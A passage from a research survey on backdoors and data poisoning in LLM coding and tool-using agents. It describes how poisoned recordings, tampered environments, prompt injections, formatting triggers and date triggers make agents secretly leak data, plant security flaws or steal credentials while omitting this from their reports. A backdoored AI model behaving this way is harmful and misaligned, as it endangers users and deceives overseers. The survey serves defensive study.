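Active and query triggers both arrive in a message, but different people send it. In Wang and colleagues' active attack, the attacker has to reach the agent and type the trigger. Yang and colleagues point out that if a query trigger is a common word, ordinary users will unknowingly set off the backdoor, so the attacker can affect far more people.

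Passive and observation triggers differ in a similar way, by whether the attacker has to plant them. Wang and colleagues' attacker plants a button or a product, while Yang and colleagues' attacker relies on the Adidas shoes that the shop already sells. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues had also relied on existing content, using text in the victim's files as the trigger. With a coding agent, the attacker would either add a comment to someone's project or choose a trigger that the project already contains.

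Yang and colleagues' thought attack category describes the payload, whereas their other two categories describe the position of the trigger. An attack can therefore be both an observation attack and a thought attack, as in Syros and colleagues' TODO example, which involves an extra tool call but still produces the correct final list.

In 2024, neither team tested a trigger in a tool result that made the agent carry out a hidden action and then complete the user's task. Wang and colleagues' operating-system agent did behave this way, but its trigger was in the user's message. In both teams' experiments with triggers in tool results, the payload either replaced the user's task or visibly changed its outcome.

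### Attempts to remove or detect the backdoors

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair their attacked models for the operating-system and shopping tasks by fine-tuning them further on clean recordings, both with and without telling the defender which parts of the network the attack had changed. The repair made almost no difference. Across all the models, the attack success rate was between 92% and 100% before the repair and between 90% and 100% after it, and in two cases it went up.

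The repair used little clean data, though. It came to 30% of each task's recordings, or about 60 for the operating system and 105 for shopping. Rubel and colleagues later removed most of their code-completion backdoors with gigabytes of clean code. There is also reason to expect clean recordings to work poorly here in any quantity, because none of them contains the trigger, so the model gets no examples of the right response to it.

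The result shows that a short round of ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so users who adapt a downloaded model to their own work can't count on that to make it safe. Agent backdoors aren't necessarily permanent, though. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors reliably stopped tool-calling agents from carrying out the payload, although some could still recognize the trigger.

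Yang and colleagues instead tried to detect their backdoors while the model was running. They adapted an existing detector that compares a model's internal activations as it writes with those from clean runs and flags unusual ones. When set to give false alarms on 5% of clean examples, it missed at least 95% of the query attacks and every observation attack. When they told it which step to examine, which a real defender couldn't know, it still missed between 83% and 91% of the query attacks and all the observation attacks.

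They attribute this to the detector being built for models that sort text into categories, where the whole output is a single label. An agent's thought can be many words long, and the attacker has influenced only a few of them.

### Short tasks, small models and typed actions

Neither team's agents worked on software projects. Wang and colleagues' shell tasks came closest, but their trigger was in the user's message. The triggers in tool results were all on web pages or in an online shop. Nobody had yet shown that a trigger in a source file would work on an agent, though it was reasonable to expect it to work just as well, since the model also receives source files as text.

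The tasks were also very short. In Zeng and colleagues' recordings, the operating-system and shopping tasks took fewer than four turns on average. Web navigation took one turn, because the model is given the page and the correct clicks so far, and only has to choose the next click from a set of options. Wang and colleagues added the hidden button to those options as well as to the page, so the agent saw the trigger immediately before it had to act. A coding agent may encounter a trigger in the middle of hundreds of tool results, and must then do a lot of competent work afterwards for the attack to go unnoticed.

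The models had between 6 and 13 billion parameters and could do little competent work. Yang and colleagues' clean agent completed only 11% of its operating-system tasks. They were right that the backdoors did little harm to the agents' other abilities, but the agents had very little ability to lose on these tasks. An attacker who wants people to use a coding model has to preserve skills that are much harder to train and easier to damage.

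Finally, these agents typed their actions as ordinary text. The model would write a line naming an action, followed by a command or a search term, and the harness would detect that pattern and carry out the action. Modern harnesses use structured tool calls instead. Syros and colleagues argue that the typed format ties the older backdoors to the harness they were trained with, because another harness wouldn't recognize the typed action. This limits where an attack could spread more than whether it could work at all, since a structured call is also text that the model learns to produce.

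Later researchers removed several of these limits, though not all at once. When Li and colleagues tested their defence in 2025, they still poisoned half the training data. They reasoned that an attacker who controls the training can poison as much of the data as they like, so a defence should be tested against the hardest case. They put all their triggers in the user's instruction and did not test triggers in tool results, which are harder to see.

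The same year, *Malice in Agentland* showed that a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make agents leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. In 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text can survive the later stages of training, so an attacker may not need access to the agent's recordings.

Syros and colleagues moved the attack to native tool calls and long coding tasks in November 2026. They still needed a lot of poisoned data, equal to 25% or 50% of their clean data. Model size has changed least, since their two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, were no larger than the 2024 models.

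## 2025: poisoned agent recordings and poisoned environments

Both 2024 teams added the poisoned recordings to the training data themselves. An outsider would first need a way to get them in, and there are several, given how developers now collect recordings.

### Why agents learn from other agents

An agent that learns by imitation needs thousands of examples of long tasks done well, far more than people could reasonably write. Developers therefore run a strong model, the teacher, on real tasks in a harness and record everything it reads and does. They then fine-tune a smaller or cheaper model, the student, on the recordings. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

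*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of this kind built at NVIDIA. Two open-weight teacher models produced 207,489 recordings by working on issues from 20,000 real pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Fine-tuning on these recordings raised a 30-billion-parameter coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 Python issues, from 51.6% to 61.7% of issues fixed. A general-purpose model of the same size went from 22% to 56%. Small datasets help too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an earlier model gained 14 percentage points on the same test from fewer than 500 successful recordings.

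Even developers who rely on reinforcement learning typically begin with supervised training on agent recordings, according to *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026).

Much of the material is public and handled by several groups. *Orchard* (2026) openly released training tools and data, including 107,000 coding recordings from several teacher models. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) pooled open datasets containing over 180,000 tasks from more than 3,500 repositories. Strangers can also contribute recordings directly. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announced that users can upload raw session logs from Claude Code and Codex to the company's dataset-sharing site, and listed training data as one use. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* invites programmers to donate their sessions to a dataset that anyone can train on. The donation software first removes private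 details to protect the donor, but this does not protect people who train on the dataset from poisoned recordings.

Developers do filter recordings. Ahmad and colleagues threw out runs that ended early, produced no change, altered the project's tests, contained malformed tool calls or looked up the answer in the version history. These filters catch poor work and cheating, but a run with one extra, well-formed call to an outside server could pass all of them. The run wouldn't have to fix the issue, since only about 65,000 of the recordings in the final dataset did.

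### Three ways in, tested on customer service and web browsing

A team led by the business-software company ServiceNow published *Malice in Agentland* in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested three routes for an attacker:

- supplying poisoned recordings, for example by adding them to a public dataset;
- publishing a useful model that already has a backdoor, for developers to fine-tune;
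- tampering with a website or tool that the teacher uses, so that the teacher produces the poisoned recordings itself.

None of the agents in these tests wrote code. Some did customer service for an online shop or an airline in τ-bench, a test in which the agent looks up and changes orders by calling tools while another language model plays the customer. Others browsed the test websites of WebArena. Any conclusions about coding agents are therefore inferred from agents that use the same loop for different work.

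In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, three of the team, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, illustrate the attack with a product manager who gives an agent confidential sales figures and asks for a strategy memo. During its research, the agent opens a blog post where an attacker has hidden an innocuous paragraph. The agent sends the whole request to the attacker, then delivers a good memo.

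This is the combination missing from the 2024 experiments, in which a trigger in a tool result sets off a hidden action and the agent then finishes the user's job. The customer-service recordings had this form. Write oᵢ for what the agent reads at step i and aᵢ for what it does next. A poisoned recording is then

(o₁, a₁), …, (o†, a†), …, (o_T, a_T)

where o† is an ordinary result with the trigger added and a† is the leak. The other steps can stay as they were.

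### Eighty recordings failed and a hundred succeeded

For the customer-service data, a 72-billion-parameter teacher model attempted each of 500 shop tasks ten times, and the team kept about 4,000 successful conversations. They then added poisoned conversations in which a tool returned a customer's record with a paragraph of privacy boilerplate attached, and the agent responded by sending the customer's details to an outside address.

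The web data consisted of about 45,000 single steps, each pairing a page with the right action. The team copied some of these steps, added invisible text to each copy's page and replaced the action with one that sent the user's request to the attacker. The originals stayed in the dataset, so the student trained on the same page with and without the trigger, which should make the trigger's effect easier to learn.

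| Setting | Poisoned samples | Relative to clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tools | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer-service tools | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Customer-service tools | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web browsing | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
| Web browsing | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect on web agents was 225. A sample is a single step in the web data but a whole conversation in the tool data, so the higher number isn't evidence that web agents are harder to poison.

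The team's main claim is that poisoning 2% of the recordings gives a success rate above 80%. On the web, the success rate exceeded 80% with only 1% poisoned. But with tools, poisoning 2% of the recordings (80 samples) gave a success rate of only 1%.

A jump from 1% to 97% with twenty more conversations is very steep, and the exact point where it occurs probably means little. The team's margins of error for its customer-service results are the size one would expect from a few hundred test conversations with a single trained model. They don't include how much the result would change if the team retrained the model, which could be a lot near a threshold like this one. It is safer to conclude that roughly a hundred conversations were enough.

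The team sees a parallel with research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But it did not vary the amount of clean data, so its tests can't show which one matters more. In a dataset the size of *Orchard*, with 107,000 recordings, an attacker would need about a hundred poisoned recordings (less than 0.1%) if the number matters, but nearly 2,700 if the share has to stay at 2.5%.

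A developer would have had trouble noticing the poisoning from the agent's ordinary work. After clean fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 41.7% of the shop tasks. With 200, 1,000 and 2,000 poisoned conversations added, it completed 35.4%, 36.5% and 39.1%. The gap could be due to chance, and it doesn't grow with the amount of poison. Boisvert and colleagues write that the backdoored agents improved, but that is true only compared with the model before fine-tuning, which completed 22.6%. Clean recordings improved it at least as much. A developer without a clean version for comparison would see only the expected rise in the score.

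### Larger models and ordinary wording

The team then kept the number of poisoned conversations at 200 and varied the size of the model.

| Parameters | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

The smallest model needed more examples to learn the backdoor, but with 1,000 poisoned conversations its attack success rate also reached 99.7%. All four models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, and even the largest is small compared with the leading models of 2026. Still, the results provide no evidence that more capable models resist this attack better.

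Model size also affected whether the backdoor carried over to a different job. The team poisoned models only on shop conversations, then tested them on airline bookings. With 200 poisoned conversations, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of these tests and the 3-billion-parameter model in 1%. With ten times as many, the rates rose to 98% and 55%. This carryover matters because an attacker usually doesn't know what work a developer will give the finished agent. But airline and shop agents both handle customer records with similar tools, and work in a software repository is much less similar.

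In the web tests, the wording of the trigger mattered more than its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The team compared a readable passage about web accessibility with a string of random-looking session identifiers.

| Trigger | Length | Success at 5% poisoned | Success at 25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | 100 tokens | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Readable text | 500 tokens | 90.9% | About 100% |
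| Random-looking identifiers | 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random-looking identifiers | 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

The team's explanation is that random strings lack the patterns of natural language, so a model needs more examples to connect them with an action. Another possibility is that a random string doesn't stand out on web pages already full of links and identifiers. The comparison included only one kind of text on each side, so either explanation could be right.

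They also suggest that forcing a model to learn a random trigger damages its other abilities, but the evidence for this is weak. Task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4% as the share of poison rose with the 100-token string, but it was 19.4% at the higher share with the 500-token string.

If the pattern holds for code, a licence notice or a README paragraph would make a better trigger for an attacker than a string such as a commit identifier. A person reviewing the training data is also most likely to skim past readable text.

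### Clean fine-tuning left the backdoor in place

An attacker who publishes a model needs the backdoor to survive when developers fine-tune that model on their own data. To test this, the team started with heavily poisoned models, in which the poisoned samples equalled 50% of the clean data for tools and 25% for the web.

They fine-tuned the customer-service models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean samples. Seventy of these came from airline conversations and the rest from a general collection of tool-use examples. The attack success rate on airline tasks stayed above 90% throughout. When the team trained only a small add-on to the 7-billion-parameter model, as many developers do to save money, the rate stayed at 100%.

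The result is less impressive than it looks, because the clean training adjusted the model in much smaller steps than the poisoning had and made fewer passes through the data. More aggressive fine-tuning might have weakened the backdoor more, though it might also have harmed the model.

The web test was more demanding because the team trained the model on clean data from the same source they had poisoned, which showed the right actions on the same kinds of page. The backdoor still worked every time. As in the failed repair of the 2024 agents, none of the clean data contained the trigger.

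Nobody tested whether a backdoor made with the minimum dose of poison survives further training. A hundred poisoned conversations gave a success rate of 97%, and 2,000 gave a backdoor that did survive, but the two results come from different models. This matters little to an attacker who publishes a model, because they can use as much poison as they like. It matters more to an attacker who slips recordings into a public dataset, if the developer later also trains on clean data.

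The team fine-tuned only on recordings, without the reinforcement learning that many developers add afterward. They argue that rewarding an agent for finished tasks is unlikely to remove the backdoor and may reinforce it, since the agent still finishes its tasks while it leaks data. The argument is reasonable for rewards that depend only on the outcome, but they did not test it.

The team also tried filtering the training data, checking the model's weights and monitoring the running agent, but none of these solved the problem.

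### An environment that misleads the teacher

Environment poisoning requires no access to the dataset or the model. The attacker tampers with something the teacher reads while collecting recordings, and the developer's own system then produces the poisoned recordings and trains the model on them.

Suppose a tool would normally return the result o. The attacker arranges for it to return

o† = (o, t, j)

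where t is a harmless-looking trigger and j is a prompt injection that instructs the teacher to take the malicious action a†. If the teacher obeys, the harness records the pair (o†, a†) like any other step, and the student later learns from it. The injection doesn't have to work every time. It only has to work often enough to leave the required number of poisoned samples in the dataset.

In the customer-service version, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools, and the tool's results included an instruction to report the customer's personal details through what looked like a compliance log. In the web version, hidden text on a page claimed that AI agents must register the user's goal at an outside address before viewing the content.

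The web recordings also had to pass an automatic quality check. The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, explored websites without a set task. Every four steps, another copy of the model wrote a goal that would explain the explorer's actions so far. A further copy scored whether the run made sense as an attempt at that goal, and the system kept only high-scoring runs. Even so, 1,242 poisoned steps passed the check, making up 2.3% of the data. Boisvert and colleagues explain that a misled teacher still completes its main task, so the recording looks valid.

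For customer service, 5% of the samples (200) were poisoned. After fine-tuning, the student models leaked data in 100% of the customer-service tests and about 92% of the web tests. They also completed more of their ordinary tasks. The customer-service agent's completion rate rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, slightly higher than the same model's rate after clean fine-tuning, and the web agent's rose from 0.6% to 16.3%.

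### Is this only prompt injection?

In these experiments, the injected instruction itself was the trigger, and the team did not use a separate trigger t. They tested each student model with the same text that had misled the teacher. Because that text tells an agent to leak data, it may also work on an agent that nobody has tampered with. The team raises this objection in the paper and tests it by trying the same injection on the student models before fine-tuning. It succeeded 17% of the time with tools and 41% on the web, compared with 100% and about 92% after fine-tuning.

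The text was the same in both tests, so the training must have caused the increases of 83 and 51 percentage points. The attacker changed the student's behaviour through the developer's training, without ever touching the dataset.

The results don't show which part of the training made the web agent follow the injected instruction. Before fine-tuning, the agent could complete almost none of its tasks. Any good set of recordings would teach such a model to act on what it reads on a page, which might also make it more likely to follow malicious instructions. Testing a model fine-tuned on clean recordings with the same injection would settle the question, but the team reports no such comparison.

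It's also unclear whether the trained students would obey differently worded injections. If they would, the attacker has lowered their resistance in general, and other attackers could take advantage of it. If they respond only to this text, the result is much closer to a backdoor. The team concludes only that environment poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection.

The most important test for defenders would be to show a trained student the harmless trigger t without the instruction j, since a filter for injected instructions would miss t. Because t and j would always appear together in the recordings, the student could learn to respond to either. A developer who noticed the injected instructions might make things worse by deleting only those and keeping the rest of each recording. The recordings would then contain a harmless-looking cue followed by a leak, much like the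 examples written by an attacker who poisons recordings directly.

### What a poisoned repository could do to a teacher

When a coding agent is the teacher, its environment is the repository. Zhu and colleagues found that content planted there can lead a current coding agent to leak secrets. *Trojan Horse* (2026) presents a system that automates the planting. The system takes an ordinary repository and a development task, then hides a payload that runs when an agent does the task. Its makers started from 136 public repositories in nine programming languages. They target agents in everyday use, but the attack could also affect a teacher that collects recordings, which reads the same files and runs the same tests.

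An attacker would still face practical obstacles. Datasets such as the one Ahmad and colleagues used package each project as it stood at a particular time, so the attacker would have to plant the content before someone made the copy. The teacher would have to act on the planted content in enough runs, and the recordings of those runs would have to pass the filters. The attacker might also need more than a hundred poisoned recordings, because each coding recording is long. The runs in Ahmad and colleagues' dataset average between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the teacher and the harness, and the poisoned step would be one of them. None of these studies tested the whole path from a poisoned repository through a coding teacher to a backdoored student.

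If the teacher itself has a backdoor, it can also spread to the student through on-policy distillation, a newer training method. The student writes its own responses and learns to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next token, so there are no recorded answers to inspect. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes how this can happen if a small fraction of the training prompts contain the trigger. On those prompts, the teacher's probabilities favour the malicious behaviour, and each update moves the student in the same direction. A developer who checked the prompts would see only an odd phrase in some of them.

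### A sequence of cues

The agents in the ServiceNow team's experiments reacted to a single cue. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained agents to misbehave only after several cues appeared in the right order. They used a simulated online shop in which the agent is supposed to find and buy what the user wants. When triggered, the backdoored agent bought the most expensive item in the shop instead.

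The first cue is a rare token in the user's request, which makes the agent abandon the request and take a first step towards the expensive item. The shop responds with a page containing words that Qiu and colleagues had already identified as unique to that item. These words are the second cue. They trigger the next malicious step, which leads to a page with the third cue. The attacker doesn't have to plant anything in the shop, because the agent's own actions lead it from one cue to the next.

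Let tr₁, tr₂, … be the cues. The agent takes the k-th malicious action only if the latest result contains trₖ and the agent has already acted on all of tr₁, …, trₖ₋₁. If it meets some of the cues but the expected one is missing or out of order, it takes a "rollback" action and returns to the user's task. The training data contained examples of ordinary shopping, complete chains and broken chains.

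Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each malicious step succeeded in 95% to 100% of tests. In the weakest model, the three steps succeeded 99%, 98% and 95% of the time, which would give about 92% for the whole chain if the failures are independent. Incomplete chains almost never triggered the next malicious step, with a highest rate of 4%. An ordinary English word worked as well as the rare token for the opening cue. A model that also reads images learned the attack too, although Qiu and colleagues report its success on the last step as 100% in one table and 75% in another.

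A chain of cues makes a backdoor harder to find by testing, because a tester who happened on the second or third cue alone would see the agent behave normally or correct itself. A serious limitation is that the attacker must get the first cue into the user's request. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the attack is active at the start and relies on the environment only afterwards. A version for coding agents could in principle begin with a file and continue with a test result, but Qiu and colleagues didn't try one.

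They also assume the attacker runs the entire training process, which is far more control than someone who slips a few recordings into a dataset would have. The data for the first step alone included more than 1,000 poisoned examples and about 3,500 clean ones.

### Why some backdoored agents did better

Qiu and colleagues' most surprising result is that the attack could improve an agent's ordinary work. They compared each original model with a version fine-tuned on clean data and a backdoored version. They tested these in a normal shop, a shop where the first result came back empty, and a shop where each result had a 30% chance of being replaced by an unrelated page. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed by the original, clean and backdoored versions, in that order.

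| Model | Normal shop | Empty first result | Unrelated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38 / 56 / 68% | 0 / 59 / 61% | 26 / 39 / 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80 / 78 / 80% | 0 / 55 / 78% | 58 / 55 / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 6 / 3% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 4 / 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 / 18 / 10% | 1 / 22 / 10% | 1 / 8 / 7% |

The backdoored version did better than the clean one only for AgentLM and AgentEvol, which their developers had already trained on this shop. For Llama and Qwen3, the backdoor reduced the benefit of fine-tuning, except where every version failed and it made no difference.

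The broken chains probably caused the improvement. To keep the backdoor from triggering by accident, Qiu and colleagues gave the agent many examples in which an unexpected page appeared and the right response was to go back. An agent can respond the same way when a page fails to load or the wrong one appears. Normal expert recordings contain few such moments because experts rarely make mistakes.

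However, the gain in robustness is smaller than it looks in the table. Qiu and colleagues also separated the runs in which an unrelated page appeared from those in which, by chance, none did. When one appeared, the backdoored AgentLM completed 1.8% of its tasks and the clean version none. When none appeared, they completed 64.6% and 54.2%. Nearly all of AgentLM's advantage in that test therefore came from doing better on undisturbed shopping tasks. AgentEvol provides better evidence of robustness, since its backdoored version completed 8.8% of the disturbed tasks and its clean version none. In another test, where the empty result came in the third round, the backdoored AgentLM did slightly worse than the clean one, at 3% against 7%.

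A developer choosing between downloaded models by their scores could still prefer a backdoored one, since the backdoored AgentLM scored 68% and the clean version 56%. But the comparison doesn't show that the backdoor itself improves the score. Qiu and colleagues did not train a version on the recovery examples without the malicious ones, and an honest developer who did so might well get the same improvement.

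## 2026: triggers made from ordinary features of a project

Most triggers in the agent experiments of 2024 and 2025 were things someone had added, such as a hidden button, a planted paragraph or a rare token. In 2026, several teams trained models to react to ordinary features of software projects, as Schuster and colleagues had done with completion models in 2020.

### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

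The clearest example is a July 2026 experiment at AISLE, in which Mada trained five open-weight models to add a harmless marker line to their repairs of Linux kernel code. The models ranged in size from IBM's Granite, with 8 billion parameters, to OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 117 billion. Of the other three, two came from Alibaba and one from Cohere.

Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, in this mix:

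| Training examples | Number | Marker line added |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Linux kernel code | 802 | Yes |
| The same bugs and repairs in other C projects and operating systems | 787 | No |
| Repairs in Python, JavaScript and Go | 775 | No |
| Real repairs from AISLE's benchmark system | 136 | No |

The near misses in the second row are meant to make the trigger precise. If the training data had contained only kernel repairs with the marker and Python repairs without it, a model could have fitted the data perfectly by adding the marker to all C code, or to all operating-system code. The near misses rule out both shortcuts because they show the same bugs in C code from FreeBSD, OpenBSD, nginx and similar projects, repaired without the marker. The model then has to rely on something specific to Linux. This reasoning is sound, but Mada did not train a version without the near misses, so nobody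 knows how much they contributed.

Mada then gave every model the same 941 test prompts. Of these, 613 concerned the kernel, with 150 using files whose paths had appeared in training and 463 using files held back from it. The remaining 328 were split almost evenly between other C projects and a mixture of other languages and real repairs. All five models added the marker to every kernel repair and to nothing else, and they fixed the bug every time. The marker usually appeared a few lines into the function and looked like a leftover debugging message. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics card, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

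With no misfires in 328 prompts, a model's true false-trigger rate could still be as high as 0.9% (at 95% confidence).

The held-out test is also narrow, because all 463 of its prompts come from only four kernel files. Mada reports that the result held across nine parts of the kernel, but four files can belong to at most four parts. The two sample repairs in the post are to functions of a few lines that look written for the experiment rather than copied from the kernel. If the training examples were similar, the test is stronger evidence that the backdoor works on new file paths than that it works on real kernel code.

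It is also unclear what the models recognized. Mada says they used file paths and coding style, as a person would. But the near misses contain the same bugs and repairs as the kernel examples, so the path may have been the easiest difference to learn. Mada could have settled the question by showing the models kernel code under a neutral path and other code under a kernel path, but did not. This matters for defence because renaming a folder would disarm a backdoor that depends on the path, but not one that recognizes how kernel programmers write.

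AISLE sells a security product that companies can run on their own machines with a model of their choice, and its post ends by inviting readers to contact the company. AISLE therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that downloaded models are risky. The counts are simple to check, so this interest is no reason to doubt them, but it may explain why the post describes the attack as trivial and says little about its limits.

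The biggest limitation is that the task was simpler than a working agent's. Each prompt contained a bug report and the vulnerable code, and the model replied with one edit. A working agent would have to find the file, make the change, run the tests and respond to the results. The payload was also the same line every time, which made it unusually easy to learn. It would be easy to spot too, since a kernel programmer who used the model for a week would see that stray line in every patch. A real attacker would want a security flaw that suited the surrounding code, which is harder to teach.

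### Formatting as the trigger

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) planted real security flaws, using the formatting of a Python file as the trigger. Many programmers use an automatic formatter, which changes line breaks and spacing according to fixed rules without changing what the program does. From the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, the team excluded those that had no code or took no contributions, and found that 68% of the rest enforced a style on proposed changes. According to the paper's plain-language summary, editor plugins apply the formatting automatically, so developers have no reason to think of it as part of what they tell the model.

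The attacker in this study fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it. In the first round of training, the model learns to tell five popular styles apart by completing real scripts written in them. In the second, it trains on scripts in the trigger style completed with an insecure function, and an equal number of scripts without that style completed with a secure one. These paired examples serve the same purpose as Mada's near misses. The second round used between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the flaw, many more than Mada needed for a fixed line.

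The table gives results for the main model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. Each cell shows how often the model's code had the intended flaw, first when the script was in the trigger style and then when it was unformatted.

| Flaw | Generated scripts | Real scripts suited to the flaw | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 94.9 / 3.2% | 90.9 / 5.8% | 46.8 / 1.4% |
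| Access to files outside the intended folder | 87.6 / 12.8% | 64.8 / 5.4% | 29.8 / 0.0% |
| Running an outsider's system commands | 93.0 / 24.4% | 80.9 / 3.6% | 30.8 / 0.4% |
| Running an outsider's script in a web page | 94.1 / 17.7% | 95.2 / 9.5% | 83.2 / 0.6% |
| Running an outsider's database commands | 67.2 / 25.3% | 35.3 / 1.1% | 1.0 / 0.0% |

The headline figure of 95% comes from generated scripts like those in the training data. On random real scripts, the rate was between 1% and 83%. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a function that doesn't use a database can't have a database flaw. The middle column is the best guide to what would happen to a developer writing the kind of code the attacker targets.

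The untouched model wrote the same flaws in 2% to 29% of the unformatted generated scripts, so most of the high rates in the false-trigger column are ordinary errors, not the backdoor misfiring. Because these results compare the trigger style only with unformatted code, they don't show how well the backdoored model distinguishes that style from another formatter's.

Tran and colleagues also trained models to respond to a fixed phrase, as Hubinger and colleagues had done in *Sleeper Agents*. Formatting usually worked better than the phrase. For unchecked input in random real scripts, formatting succeeded 46.8% of the time and the phrase 7.2%. The team thinks this is because formatting runs through the whole script, so the model has many chances to detect it. If so, formatting would be a promising trigger for an agent, which has to detect triggers among a lot of other text. However, the team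 tested only the completion of a single function.

The paper understates how much the attack reduced the model's ordinary coding ability. It gives the loss as under 5% in one place and under 6% in another, but its results on two standard tests show losses of between 2.5 and 11.6 percentage points, with an average of nearly 7. A user who compared the model with the original might notice the difference.

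Tran and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, reported the flaw, so a developer who ran the same scan on the finished code would get a warning about every successful attack in the table. Telling the model in the prompt to avoid the flaw left the attack success rates almost exactly the same.

### The date as the trigger

Harnesses often give the model today's date, and in *Sleeper Cell* (March 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues used it as a backdoor trigger. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do small programming jobs in a terminal and, when the date was 2026 or later, to add a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside server. Hubinger and colleagues had also used the year as a trigger, but their model only wrote insecure code and did not issue a command for the harness to execute.

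The team had GPT-5 write 1,000 requests and conversations and made two versions of each, one with an earlier date and only the command the user needed, and the other with the 2026 date and the extra command. After fine-tuning the model on both versions, the team measured an attack success rate of 98.1% and a false-trigger rate of 0.9%. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the extra command only in 2026 and never mentioning it, raised the success rate to 99.6% and lowered the false-trigger rate to 0.7%.

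Even at a misfire rate of 0.7%, the chance of at least one misfire in 100 tasks is about 50%. The test set was also small. The team ran about a hundred conversations at 21 settings of the model's randomness.

In March, Pallakonda and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning was needed to stop the model from mentioning the extra command in its replies. Their own figures gave this little support, since the model mentioned the command in 0.23% of replies without that step and 0.16% with it. *SilentCall*, their September follow-up (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), dropped the claim. With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning alone gave success rates of at least 99.6%, and under standard settings no reply mentioned the theft.

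The backdoored model left the upload out of its final replies because of how the team made the poisoned examples. They inserted the extra command into a clean conversation and kept the original final reply, so the model learned to describe only the legitimate work. An untampered model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when the team showed it the same command in its history. An agent's own account of its work is therefore poor evidence of what it did. Checking each command before it ran did catch the theft.

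The follow-up also gives the best evidence so far on how much poisoned data such an attack needs. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, the team varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, which the ServiceNow team had not done in 2025. They counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when 750 were nearly half of the data. Most runs with about 1,000 or more did. The share of poisoned data didn't predict the outcome, so a developer can't prevent the backdoor by adding more clean examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance, and four runs with the same data and almost the same final training error had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

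Clean examples did affect the false-trigger rate. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of clean prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when there were fewer. This supports the reasoning behind Mada's mix, which had about two clean examples for every poisoned one.

The threshold is much higher than the hundred or so poisoned conversations that were enough for the ServiceNow team's customer-service agent, so a figure from one experiment is a poor guide to the next. One possible reason is the difference in triggers, since a paragraph of boilerplate in a tool result is a bigger change than a different year in the instructions. This is only a guess, because the two teams also used different models and training methods.

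### When the context changes the code but nobody planted a trigger

A project's subject can lead a model to write less secure code even when no attacker is known to be involved. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 50 programming tasks. It paired each task with each of 121 versions of a short description of who the code was for, and sent each pair five times.

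The model's code was vulnerable 19% of the time without such a description and 27.2% of the time when the description was of an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time.

The Tibet figure may overstate the effect because it comes from 250 responses and is one striking result among 121 combinations. Another language model judged which code was vulnerable, and its judgments matched a human reviewer's on 91% of a sample of 85 responses. Still, the political descriptions had nothing to do with the programming tasks, so they should not have affected an unbiased model's code.

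CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which made its code worse as a side effect. The size of the effect fits an accident better than a deliberate backdoor, because the two rates differ by only 8 percentage points, while Mada's differed by 100.

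CrowdStrike put the descriptions in the model's standing instructions, not in project files. An agent would also read the same information in a README, but CrowdStrike did not test that. The finding also makes backdoors harder to identify, because someone who sees a model write worse code for one kind of project cannot tell from that difference alone whether anybody intended it.

### Cheap demonstrations by security practitioners

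Several security professionals have built tampered models to show how little tampering costs. Few used repository content as the trigger, and one model that attracted a lot of attention had no reported trigger.

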